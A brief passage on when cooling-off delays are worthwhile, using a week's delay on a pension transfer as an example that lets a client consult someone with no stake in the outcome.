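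Delays are most useful for preventing irreversible losses that a trial would reveal too late. They also do the least harm for kinds of decisions that are rarely urgent. Delaying a pension transfer by a week usually makes little difference, and it gives the client time to ask someone who has no stake in it.
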